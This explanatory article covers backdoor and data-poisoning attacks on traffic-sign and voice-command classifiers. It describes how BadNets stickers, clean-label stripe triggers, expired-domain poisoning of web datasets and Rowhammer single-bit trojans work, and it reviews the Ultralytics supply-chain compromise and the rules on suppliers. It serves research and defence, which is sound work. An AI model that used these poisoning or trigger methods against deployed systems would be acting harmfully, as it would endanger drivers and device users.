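# Backdoor attacks on traffic sign, voice command and other safety-relevant classifiers

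## What a backdoor is and how image and speech classifiers work

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on American road signs was less than 1% lower than that of an honestly trained network. One of the triggers was a yellow Post-it note.

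Backdoors (some authors say "trojans") matter most where software acts on a classifier's output at once, with little checking by a person, as with traffic sign recognition and voice commands. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked manuals and company websites and found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have cameras that read traffic signs. The trigger has to be rare in everyday use, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. If lamp posts were the trigger, for example, a car would misread signs so often that it would soon be taken off the market.

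Researchers have trained many backdoored models in software. The main dispute is over how far their results carry over to a moving car or a loudspeaker in a kitchen, which depends largely on how these classifiers work and what other software surrounds them.

### Labels, weights and validation

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" for a picture or "go" for a voice recording. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output in many simple arithmetic steps using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gu and colleagues write such a network as a function $F_\Theta: \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^M$, where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. The function takes in $N$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and outputs $M$ numbers, one per class, which serve as probabilities. The class with the highest probability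 is the model's answer.

Nobody types the weights in. A developer collects examples, attaches the correct class to each as its label, and runs a training program that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. In symbols, the program looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $S$ examples, $z_i$ is its label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Finding the very best weights is computationally out of reach, so the program settles for good ones.

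The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training to form a validation set. The share of these that the model classifies correctly is the usual evidence that it works, but this evidence covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to include. A user who doesn't know about the yellow note has no reason to include stop signs with yellow notes.

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many developers take a pre-trained model published by someone else and fine-tune it. They continue the training on a smaller dataset of their own, sometimes replacing only the last few layers. Gu and colleagues say this takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. Fine-tuning is faster because the early layers already respond to edges and simple shapes, so they are useful for almost any picture. The fine-tuned network may also keep anything else the publisher trained into those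 layers, such as a backdoor.

### From camera to driving software

In a car the classifier is one link in a chain.

1. A camera behind the windscreen takes a picture many times a second.
2. An object detector finds the signs in the picture and draws a box around each.
3. A classifier names the sign in each box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and name signs in a single pass, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN pick out promising regions first and name their contents afterwards, with better accuracy.
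4. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so that twenty sightings of one sign count as one sign.
5. The driving software, or just the dashboard display, acts on the result.

Most academic work on traffic sign classifiers concerns step 3, and much of it uses one dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about ten hours of daytime video that they recorded on German roads in 2010, at 25 frames a second, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). It has 51,840 pictures in 43 classes, with exactly 30 pictures of each of more than 1,700 physical signs. The pictures of each sign are spread over the car's approach, so they include both small distant views and blurred close ones. The best networks already outperformed the human test subjects on these pictures.

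Every GTSRB picture is cropped to a single sign with a narrow margin, so step 2, finding the sign, has already been done correctly. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, from the same group at the Institut für Neuroinformatik, tests that step separately on 900 whole street scenes, each containing zero to six signs. A backdoor result on GTSRB doesn't show whether the detector would have found the sign with the trigger on it, or how large the trigger would be in the picture at forty metres.

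Steps 4 and 5 also matter, because a wrong answer in one frame does not by itself mean the car has made an error. Wang and colleagues tested this on four recent car models. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Ordinary tracking typically drops a sign within three seconds, but three of the four models still had the hidden sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only once the car had passed the spot.

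That memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Hiding a sign requires the attack to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while a false sign has to be detected only once. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that works in half of all frames, which may never hide a real sign and still make a false one appear every time. Their tests used adversarial stickers, which are discussed below, but the same reasoning applies to any error in single frames, including one caused by a backdoor. If a backdoor makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in nine frames out of ten, the system might still register a stop sign from the tenth. The evidence for stop signs is thin, though, because only two of the four cars recognised them, and only one of those two had the long memory.

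### From microphone to command

The speech systems covered here are voice command recognisers, also called keyword spotters. They are small models that assign a short recording to one of a fixed set of words, and they do much less than software that transcribes whole sentences.

The chain starts with a microphone, whose signal the device measures (samples) at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second. One second of sound is then a list of 16,000 numbers. The device usually turns this list into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, where each point gives the strength of one pitch at one moment. The standard method is the short-time Fourier transform, which Xin and Lv (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, use as well. For a list of samples, the strength of frequency $f$ at time $t$ comes out as

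$$S_{t,f} = \left| \sum_{n} x_n \, w_{n-t} \, e^{-2\pi i f n} \right|$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th number in the list, the window $w$ cuts out a short stretch around time $t$ (counted in samples), and the exponential term picks out the frequency $f$ (in cycles per sample) within that stretch. Gouda, Kanetkar and colleagues (2018), in *Speech Recognition*, shrank each one-second spectrogram to a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers in place of 16,000, and trained image classifiers on it. A spoken word in this form is a small image, which is a large part of why attacks on road sign models carry over to speech so readily.

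A small network then outputs a probability for each word, and a few simple rules turn the probabilities into a command, for example by dropping a second "stop" that comes right after the first.

The usual dataset, Google's Speech Commands, has 105,829 recordings, each at most one second long, of 35 words spoken by 2,618 people (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). Warden chose ten of the words as useful commands for robots and household devices, including "stop" (3,872 recordings) and "go" (3,880). His standard test has twelve equally frequent answers: the ten command words, "unknown word" and "silence". His best example model was 88.2% accurate on this test.

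These clips make the model look more accurate than it would be in use, much as the cropped pictures in GTSRB do. Each clip holds one word, roughly in the middle, whereas a real device receives continuous sound with nothing to mark where words begin. When Warden ran his baseline model on a ten-minute stream, it correctly identified 46% of the spoken words.

### How little time there is

At 25 frames a second, a new picture arrives every 40 milliseconds, and the system has to complete every step from detector to tracker within that interval to keep up. Signs in the German footage stayed in view for only about 5 to 250 frames, or 0.2 to 10 seconds.

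Keyword spotters have more time per answer but tighter limits on computing power, energy and heat. Warden explains that the model must run on the device because sending all sound from all devices to a server would be costly and bad for privacy. It runs around the clock on a weak processor. On a phone it drains the battery, and a plugged-in speaker can shed only a limited amount of heat. The model must therefore be small. It must also answer quickly, because users expect an immediate sign that the device has heard them.

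This leaves little time for security checks during use. Some of the best-known checks run the model many times for each input. The check in Xin and Lv's SpeechGuard makes several copies of each recording, adds a different disturbance to each copy, and compares the network's outputs. Suppose a road sign classifier needs 5 milliseconds per image. Checking 20 copies one after another would take 100 milliseconds, and two more frames would arrive in that time. Running the copies in parallel is faster but requires a bigger processor.

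### The formal definition

Gu and colleagues define a backdoor through a secret property of the input. Let $P(x)$ equal 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Let $\Theta^*$ be the weights that honest training would have produced, and $\Theta^{adv}$ the attacker's weights. The user has a validation set $D_{valid}$ and accepts the model only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on that set reaches some threshold $a^*$. The attacker then needs two things:

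$$\mathcal{A}\left(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}\right) \geq a^*$$

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x)=1: \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The function $l(x)$ gives the label the attacker wants for each input with the trigger. In the stop sign case, $P(x)=1$ for a stop sign with the sticker, and $l(x)$ is "speed limit". An attacker who would accept any wrong label needs only the inequality.

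The first condition requires only that average accuracy on the user's validation set of clean inputs be high enough, so a backdoored model may differ from an honest one on individual clean pictures. This is slightly weaker than the common summary, "correct wherever $P(x)=0$". Because the attacker does not know the validation set, they have to aim for good accuracy on clean inputs in general.

Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that detects only the sticker, with a last layer that lets the sticker network's output override the other's. An attacker who can't change the network's design has to fit both into a single set of weights. Data poisoning can do this with the ordinary training program. It means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Here, the attacker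 puts the sticker on some of the training pictures and labels all of those "speed limit". Only the sticker predicts the label in these pictures, so the program lowers the loss by making the weights respond to it. The unaltered pictures still train the network to recognise signs without the sticker.

### Where the attacker stands

The definition does not specify how the attacker influences the weights. An attacker can be in one of four main positions, which differ considerably in what the attacker can access.

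| Attacker's position | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies training data | Some of the examples, sometimes their labels | The other examples, the network's design, the training program |
| Trains the model for the user | Examples, labels, training settings, final weights | The design, if the user has fixed it; the user's validation set |
| Publishes a pre-trained model | Everything about the published model | The user's own data and the fine-tuning |
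| Alters stored weights | The numbers in the finished file | The training that produced them, usually also the original data |

A data supplier is in the weakest position, particularly when someone else assigns the labels. The attacker then needs a clean-label attack, in which every altered example still carries its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker does not control the labels, and note that clean-label attacks typically require more altered examples. Warden collected most of the recordings in the Speech Commands dataset from volunteers through a public website. A paid worker then typed the word heard in each clip, and Warden removed every clip where this did not match the requested word. This check would have caught an attacker who said "stop" when the site asked for "go", but probably not one who said "go" with a faint tone in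 the background.

The trainer has the most freedom. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to add examples, change the training program's settings, or even set weights by hand. A publisher has to plan for fine-tuning, which may remove the backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks designed to survive a user's retraining of the last few layers. The publisher may not know the user's classes, so Gu and colleagues require only that the trigger change the answer, whatever the new label is. An attacker with access to stored weights can add a backdoor after honest training, without the original dataset. One method works backwards from the finished network to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on outside data.

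In all four positions, the trigger must also appear while the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data at the time of use. In practice, someone has to put a sticker on the stop sign or play the sound near the device. The exception is a natural trigger, an ordinary object or sound that may also occur by chance. For example, Xin and Lv cite a speech attack triggered by ambient noise.

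### Adversarial examples

Stickers on stop signs also appear in research on adversarial examples, a separate and larger field that news reports tend to confuse with backdoor attacks. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker takes the finished model, or a similar one, and searches for a pattern that fools it, so the pattern depends on the model's weights. Gu and colleagues call such weaknesses bugs in non-malicious models. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern first and then makes the model respond to it, so the trigger can be as plain as a Post-it note.

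An attacker usually cannot access a car maker's model, so they have to design adversarial stickers on a substitute model and hope the stickers also fool the car. Wang and colleagues measured how often this works. They combined three published methods for hiding signs with two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign, and tested each of the 30 combinations three times, at 5 miles an hour in afternoon sun. The stickers never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same model of car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

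An attacker with a backdoor in the car's own model does not need the attack to transfer from a substitute model, so that low figure is not reassuring about backdoors. The long memory for signs, however, is an obstacle to both kinds of attack.

Defences against adversarial examples do not automatically work against backdoors either. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if the problem of adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are designed to recognise a certain property of an input and treat inputs that have it differently.

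### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoning rate

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, excluding inputs for which that answer is correct. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

It matters which copy of GTSRB an experiment used, because the copies differ in size. Stallkamp and colleagues put 12,630 of the 51,840 pictures in the test set, which leaves 39,210 for training. Activeloop's *GTSRB Dataset*, a ready-to-load copy, lists 39,209. A copy on the sharing site Hugging Face has only 26,640, about half of the total, and probably leaves out the quarter that the original competition used for validation. A poisoning rate of 1% means 392 pictures in Activeloop's copy and 266 in the Hugging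 Face copy.

This example uses the larger copy and invented results. An attacker pastes a yellow square onto 390 training pictures of various signs and relabels them all "80 km/h". The poisoning rate is 390 / 39,209, or 1.0%. The dataset has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so 390 pictures is only as many as it has of 13 signs. The trained model classifies 12,378 of the 12,630 clean test pictures correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.0%. To measure the attack success rate, the attacker pastes the square onto the test pictures as well. If 630 of them already show an 80 km/h sign and are left out, 12,000 remain. If the model classifies 11,400 of these as "80 km/h", the attack success rate is 95%.

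Suppose that an attacker carries out a clean-label attack on Speech Commands by mixing a faint tone into 388 of the 3,880 recordings of "go", and that a developer trains on the entire dataset. A paper could correctly report this as 10% of the "go" recordings or as 0.37% of all 105,829 recordings, so a reader comparing papers has to know which figure each one uses. Xin and Lv add their altered recordings to the originals and divide by the number of originals, which gives a slightly higher rate than dividing by the total, but the difference is negligible at rates this low. If the model scores 87.9% on Warden's test, a user who expected about 88.2% has no reason to reject it. If the attacker then adds the tone to 400 test recordings of "stop" and the model classifies 380 of them as "go", the attack success rate is again 95%.

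Excluding inputs whose correct label is the attacker's target matters more here than on GTSRB. In Warden's test, one clip in twelve really is "go". If those clips stayed in, a perfect model with no backdoor would show an attack success rate of 8.3%.

The same percentage can also come from very different tests. In both examples the attacker used a digital trigger, which software edits into the file. A physical trigger exists in the world and reaches the model through a camera or microphone, so distance, glare, blur or echo can alter it. A 95% rate with a digital trigger therefore does not predict the rate with a real sticker.

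## How a backdoored model could reach a car or a voice assistant

A sticker on a stop sign has no effect unless the car's model already has the matching backdoor. Researchers have looked for weak points in the sites that distribute models, the software that trains them, the web pages that supply training images, and the memory of the computer that runs the finished model. They found many, as well as at least one large break-in. But nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoored image or speech model in a product on sale.

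### Model hubs

In 2017 the most popular source of pre-trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki for users of the Caffe machine-learning software. Gu and colleagues examined how people found, downloaded and checked its 39 models, most of which did image recognition, such as naming flowers or car models. Each entry typically linked to a short description with a download address, because the weights were often too large for the site and were stored elsewhere. Many descriptions also gave a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. Caffe's download script checked the hash, but people who downloaded the weights by hand had to check it themselves.

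An attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or point an existing entry at one, and supply a correct hash for the bad file. They could also break into the outside server or swap the file during an unencrypted download. The hash would then no longer match, but it was doubtful that anyone would notice. Gu and colleagues found 22 descriptions with no hash. For a model called Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. The model's author had probably updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. The audit covered how the models were distributed and did not test any of them for backdoors, so it can't show whether anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

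Developers now get many of their pre-trained models from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish one. Hugging Face scans uploaded files, mainly for ordinary malware. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which can hold commands that run when someone opens the file. Such commands can attack the developer's computer even if nobody has tampered with the weights. Backdoored weights are only numbers, so a scanner that looks for commands won't detect them. Checking the file's hash doesn't help either if the attacker published the model, because a matching hash only shows that the file is the one the attacker uploaded.

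It is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside datasets and models it relies on, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because buyers often can't see how a supplier trained them.

### The Ultralytics compromise

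In December 2024, an attacker broke into the release process of Ultralytics, a Python package for training and running YOLO object detectors. The package had 61 million downloads, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer.

The attacker first submitted two proposed code changes whose branch names contained a hidden command, which the project's automated build system ran. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, traces the next step to cached files that the system reused when it built new releases. Two official releases went out with malicious code. The developers replaced them with two clean versions, but the attacker then published two more malicious ones using an old access token that nobody had revoked.

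Three of the four malicious versions installed a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's computer. The fourth sent the attacker a list of files and the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The free web service that collected this data kept only the first 100 requests for each operating system, and Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Schulz and colleagues report that the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours.

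The attacker put ordinary malware in the package's Python code and changed nothing else, so no classifier was backdoored. Schulz and colleagues checked the models because scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious. They traced the warnings to one harmless command in the model files and concluded that they were false alarms.

But the attackers could have used the same access to plant a backdoor. In the first two bad versions, the added code ran whenever a developer created a YOLO model, and code in that position could also have altered training pictures or weights. A backdoor would probably have been harder to notice than the mining. Mining uses a lot of computing power, and some users discovered the attack because Google's Colab computing service banned them for "suspected abusive activity", which a few altered weights would not have caused.

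### Training images from expired web domains

An attacker can also reach a model through its training data without breaking into anything. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of poisoning a dataset by buying expired domains that had hosted its images. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To check whether people still downloaded such datasets from scratch, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and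 logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because they answered the requests only with error messages.

The researchers then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave one particular picture the label they wanted. Since the buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, they had to choose images whose existing captions suited the attack. This laboratory demonstration involved data poisoning but not, strictly speaking, a backdoor, because it had no trigger and affected only the picture they had picked in advance.

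To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, but it belonged to a domain trader who returned an advert for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was much less thorough because about 183 million images had changed in some way since the dataset's release, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

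Publishing a hash of every image lets downloaders reject any that have changed, and six of the ten datasets now have such checks. However, these checks also reject images that a website has only resized.

Poisoned web images threaten traffic sign recognition indirectly. GTSRB is a fixed set of files, and a car maker that records its own road footage doesn't depend on other people's websites. But a developer using either source could still end up with a poisoned model by fine-tuning one that someone else had trained on web images.

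### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker who wants a physical trigger needs training pictures that show it next to other objects, and photographing thousands of such scenes is slow. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that already appear in enough pictures to serve as triggers.

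The researchers turned each image collection into a graph, with a point for each kind of object and lines weighted by the number of pictures that contain both objects. They used four standard centrality measures to find promising triggers, which are points with strong lines to many others. For each candidate, they selected neighbouring classes that rarely appear together, because a model might otherwise learn to treat one of the other objects as the trigger. They required at least five classes per trigger, each with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. They also excluded human features such as eyes and hands as triggers, because these would set off the backdoor by accident.

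Many candidates passed, including jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images. Wheels appeared often enough with ten other classes, including licence plates, mirrors and ambulances.

These collections do not already contain backdoors. The attacker has to relabel the pictures that show the trigger, so someone who can only contribute correctly labelled pictures could not use this method. Wenger and colleagues relabelled the pictures themselves and used a poisoning rate of 20%. For the three most central triggers in Open Images, the models gave the attacker's answer for 68% of pictures with the trigger on average. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice this seven-point loss, which is far larger than the loss with the stop sign sticker.

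Wheels and jeans would also make poor triggers on a road, where they are common. The search shows that material for physical triggers is easy to find, but an attack on a sign classifier would need a rarer object. None of the examples that Wenger and colleagues list has traffic signs among its classes. Models can also learn such shortcuts from unaltered data without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

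### One flipped bit

An attacker could also add a backdoor to a clean model that is already running. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OneFlip, which does this by changing a single bit of the model in the computer's memory.

This attack relies on Rowhammer, a known hardware weakness. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are so close together that a program can disturb one row by rapidly accessing the neighbouring rows. Some cells then flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

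One bit can matter a great deal because of the way computers store weights. A standard 32-bit weight has the value

$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times (1 + \text{mantissa})$$

For a weight of 0.75, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its last digit changes the exponent to 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping its first digit instead changes the weight to about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$, and the model stops working properly, which the user would notice.

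Nearly all weights lie between −1 and 1, so a weight of 1.5 is unusually large. The attacker picks a weight this large in the last layer that connects a neuron to the class they want, such as "90 km/h". They then search for a faint image pattern that raises the neuron's output from its normal 0.1 to, say, 10. The neuron now adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score for "90 km/h", which is usually enough to make the model output that class. Unlike the Post-it note, this trigger is computed, so the attacker can't freely choose what it looks like.

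Li and colleagues tested the method on GTSRB. The attack succeeded 99.35% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.16 points from 90.85%. The attack needed both the pattern and the flipped bit. The pattern alone produced the attacker's answer in 4.57% of cases, and the flipped bit alone did so in 3.27%. Of the 22,016 weights in the last layer, 1,618 were suitable, with at least 27 for every class. An earlier method needed about 32 flips on the same model, which is far harder because the memory cells that can be flipped are scattered unpredictably.

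The developer's tests before release cannot find this backdoor because the model is still clean at that point. Retraining later helps only partly. It reduced the attack's average success rate on GTSRB to about 5%, but an attacker who also tried other bits of the same weights could still find combinations that worked more than 99% of the time.

The attack remains a laboratory demonstration. Li and colleagues flipped bits on two desktop computers, using triggers made in software, without a camera. An attacker would need a copy of the model, a program running on the same physical machine, and a way to get the pattern into the model's input. The researchers consider the practical risk low, mainly because companies often keep their models confidential and getting onto the same machine may be difficult. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* has a headline about crashing vehicles, which goes well beyond the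 experiments. An attacker who can already run programs on a car's computer may also have simpler ways to cause harm.

It is unclear whether newer hardware will prevent these attacks. *ρHammer* (2025) reports that Rowhammer attacks are getting harder on newer platforms, but introduces a technique that revives them on recent Intel processors. Error-correcting memory also makes the attacks harder, but *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates them on servers that use it. OneFlip's exponent trick does not apply to the quantized models that small devices often run, because these store weights as short integers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a separate one-bit attack for quantized models, which makes such attacks relevant to voice command recognisers as well.

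### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

A successful backdoor would leave little evidence to report. It is designed so that the model still passes its owner's tests. If a car misreads a sign with a sticker on it, the error looks like any other misreading, and the attacker can remove the sticker afterwards. Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the model, because the manufacturer keeps it secret. Even the search by Carlini and colleagues covered only one poisoning method in two public datasets, and no deployed products.

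The lack of cases may still reflect what attackers want. Whoever broke into Ultralytics had access to the computers of people who train object detectors, and used that access to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns money immediately, while a backdoor in a sign classifier earns nothing until the model is in a car and someone has put the trigger on a road.

### What the rules ask of suppliers

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle's development, production and use, and to show the approval authority how they manage risks from suppliers. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation does not prescribe a specific test for backdoors in trained models, so each manufacturer has to decide how to look for them.

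Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against the manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems start to apply on later dates.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules. An ordinary household voice assistant generally falls outside the high-risk category, so Article 15 does not cover it either.

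## Software experiments on traffic sign recognition

An attacker with access to a model's training still needs a backdoor that works, which researchers usually test in software with digital triggers. In these tests, sign classifiers learn triggers very easily. Object detectors have proved harder to attack than the first papers suggested.

### The BadNets experiment

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits to learn how the attack works. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original picture. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. In the worst case, the attack failed on 0.09% of the pictures with the pixel, and the error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

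The road sign experiment was closer to a real system. It used 8,612 pictures from a dataset of American traffic signs, with a box around each sign and three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The model was Faster R-CNN, so it had to find the signs as well as classify them. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. A program used the boxes to position each trigger and scale it to the sign. The data did not include the signs' angles, so the program pasted the triggers on as if every sign faced the camera.

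For each trigger, the researchers trained one model to read stop signs as speed limits. The figures are percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
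| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Accuracy on speed limit signs fell with all three triggers, by 12 points in the case of the bomb. Most of this loss doesn't show in the average, apparently because classes with more pictures count for more. The plain mean of the three classes for the bomb model is 85.4%, not 87.1%. The flower model's average was even slightly higher than the honest model's. A user who compared the classes one by one would have had good reason to reject the bomb model if they knew what an honest network scores, but someone who has outsourced the training often doesn't know that.

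Gu and colleagues also trained three models to give a wrong answer, no matter which, for any sign with the trigger. The model trained on the yellow square classified 1.3% of signs with the square correctly, where random guessing among three classes would get about a third right. The same square lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. Some errors in a sticker test are therefore not caused by a backdoor.

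Finally, the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The 95% is the model's score for one photograph, not a success rate. The photograph shows that a real note can work, but provides almost no evidence of how often it does, because a sticker that fooled the model in only one photograph out of twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing a one-photograph test.

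### Where the trigger ends up in the network

Gu and colleagues looked for the part of the network that responds to stickers after training on these pictures. In the digit networks, they found it among the first layer's filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. The sign networks had no such filter in the first layer. The researchers think this is because triggers on road signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to assemble them from edges and patches of colour over several layers. In the last filter layer, three groups of neurons were active on average only when the picture contained the trigger.

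These neurons help to explain how a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues took the American model and adapted it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. They kept all the filter layers and retrained the three later layers from scratch on clean pictures. In the first retrained layer, let $w_{ij}$ be the weight with which neuron $i$ reads the output $h_j$ of neuron $j$ below it. Training changes this weight in proportion to

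$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i \, h_j$$

where $\delta_i$ measures how much the input to neuron $i$ contributed to the error. If neuron $j$ responds only to the trigger, then $h_j$ is zero for every clean Swedish sign, and training has no reason to change the weights that read from it. They stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neuron fires and sends what amounts to noise into the later layers.

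If this explanation is right, the errors should be scattered rather than concentrated on one chosen answer, and accuracy did fall in all five Swedish classes. The adapted model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than a model built from an American network without a backdoor (72.7%). On signs with the trigger sticker, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor survived the adaptation but was much weaker.

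A malicious publisher can strengthen the backdoor. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of neurons by a factor $k$ before the retraining. Accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1% at $k=20$ and 30.8% at $k=100$. They describe $k=20$ as causing a 25% drop with the trigger and a 3% drop on clean signs, which only partly matches their table. The first figure fits if compared with the honest network (70.2% against 45.1%). The second doesn't fit, because the clean accuracy of 68.3% is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the model with $k=1$.

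Clean accuracy kept falling as $k$ rose, to 59.4% at $k=100$. If the neurons were inactive on clean signs, multiplying their incoming weights should have barely changed this accuracy. They probably activate weakly on some clean signs, which limits how far a publisher can raise $k$ before a user notices the drop in accuracy.

### Poisoning with correct labels

A person who looks through the BadNets training data may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, avoided this by altering only pictures of the class they wanted as the false answer. To the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ they added

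$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the width of the picture, $f$ is the number of waves across it, and $\Delta$ is the strength in levels of brightness. With $f=6$ and $\Delta=20$, this produces six faint vertical stripes, which are almost invisible.

Clean-label attacks are harder because a 50 km/h sign with stripes still looks like a 50 km/h sign, so the network can learn the correct label from the sign alone. The network ignores the stripes if the attacker alters too few pictures, but if the attacker alters too many, it relies on the stripes and fails to recognise clean signs of that class. The paper describes the goal as making the stripes a sufficient but not necessary condition for the target class.

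Barni and colleagues used the 16 largest classes of GTSRB, with about 1,000 training pictures each, and altered 20% of the pictures in the target class, which is about 200 pictures or 1.25% of the training set. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 95% in every class. Across the four target signs they tried, the stripes made the model choose the attacker's target sign in 26% to 73% of cases at the weakest test strength and in 78% to 93% at the strongest.

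These rates overstate the attack's overall success because they are averages over the seven classes, out of fifteen, on which it worked best. Altering more of the target class didn't raise them much. The stripes run across the whole image, including the background, so a sticker on a sign couldn't reproduce them. The attacker would need access to the image between the camera and the classifier.

### The image-scaling attack

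An attacker can also get past a human inspector by exploiting the software that shrinks pictures. A network accepts pictures of one fixed size, so the developer's software first scales larger ones down. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. When it shrinks a picture from 800 by 800 pixels to 64 by 64, it keeps 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls everything the network receives, while a person sees almost no difference in the full-size picture.

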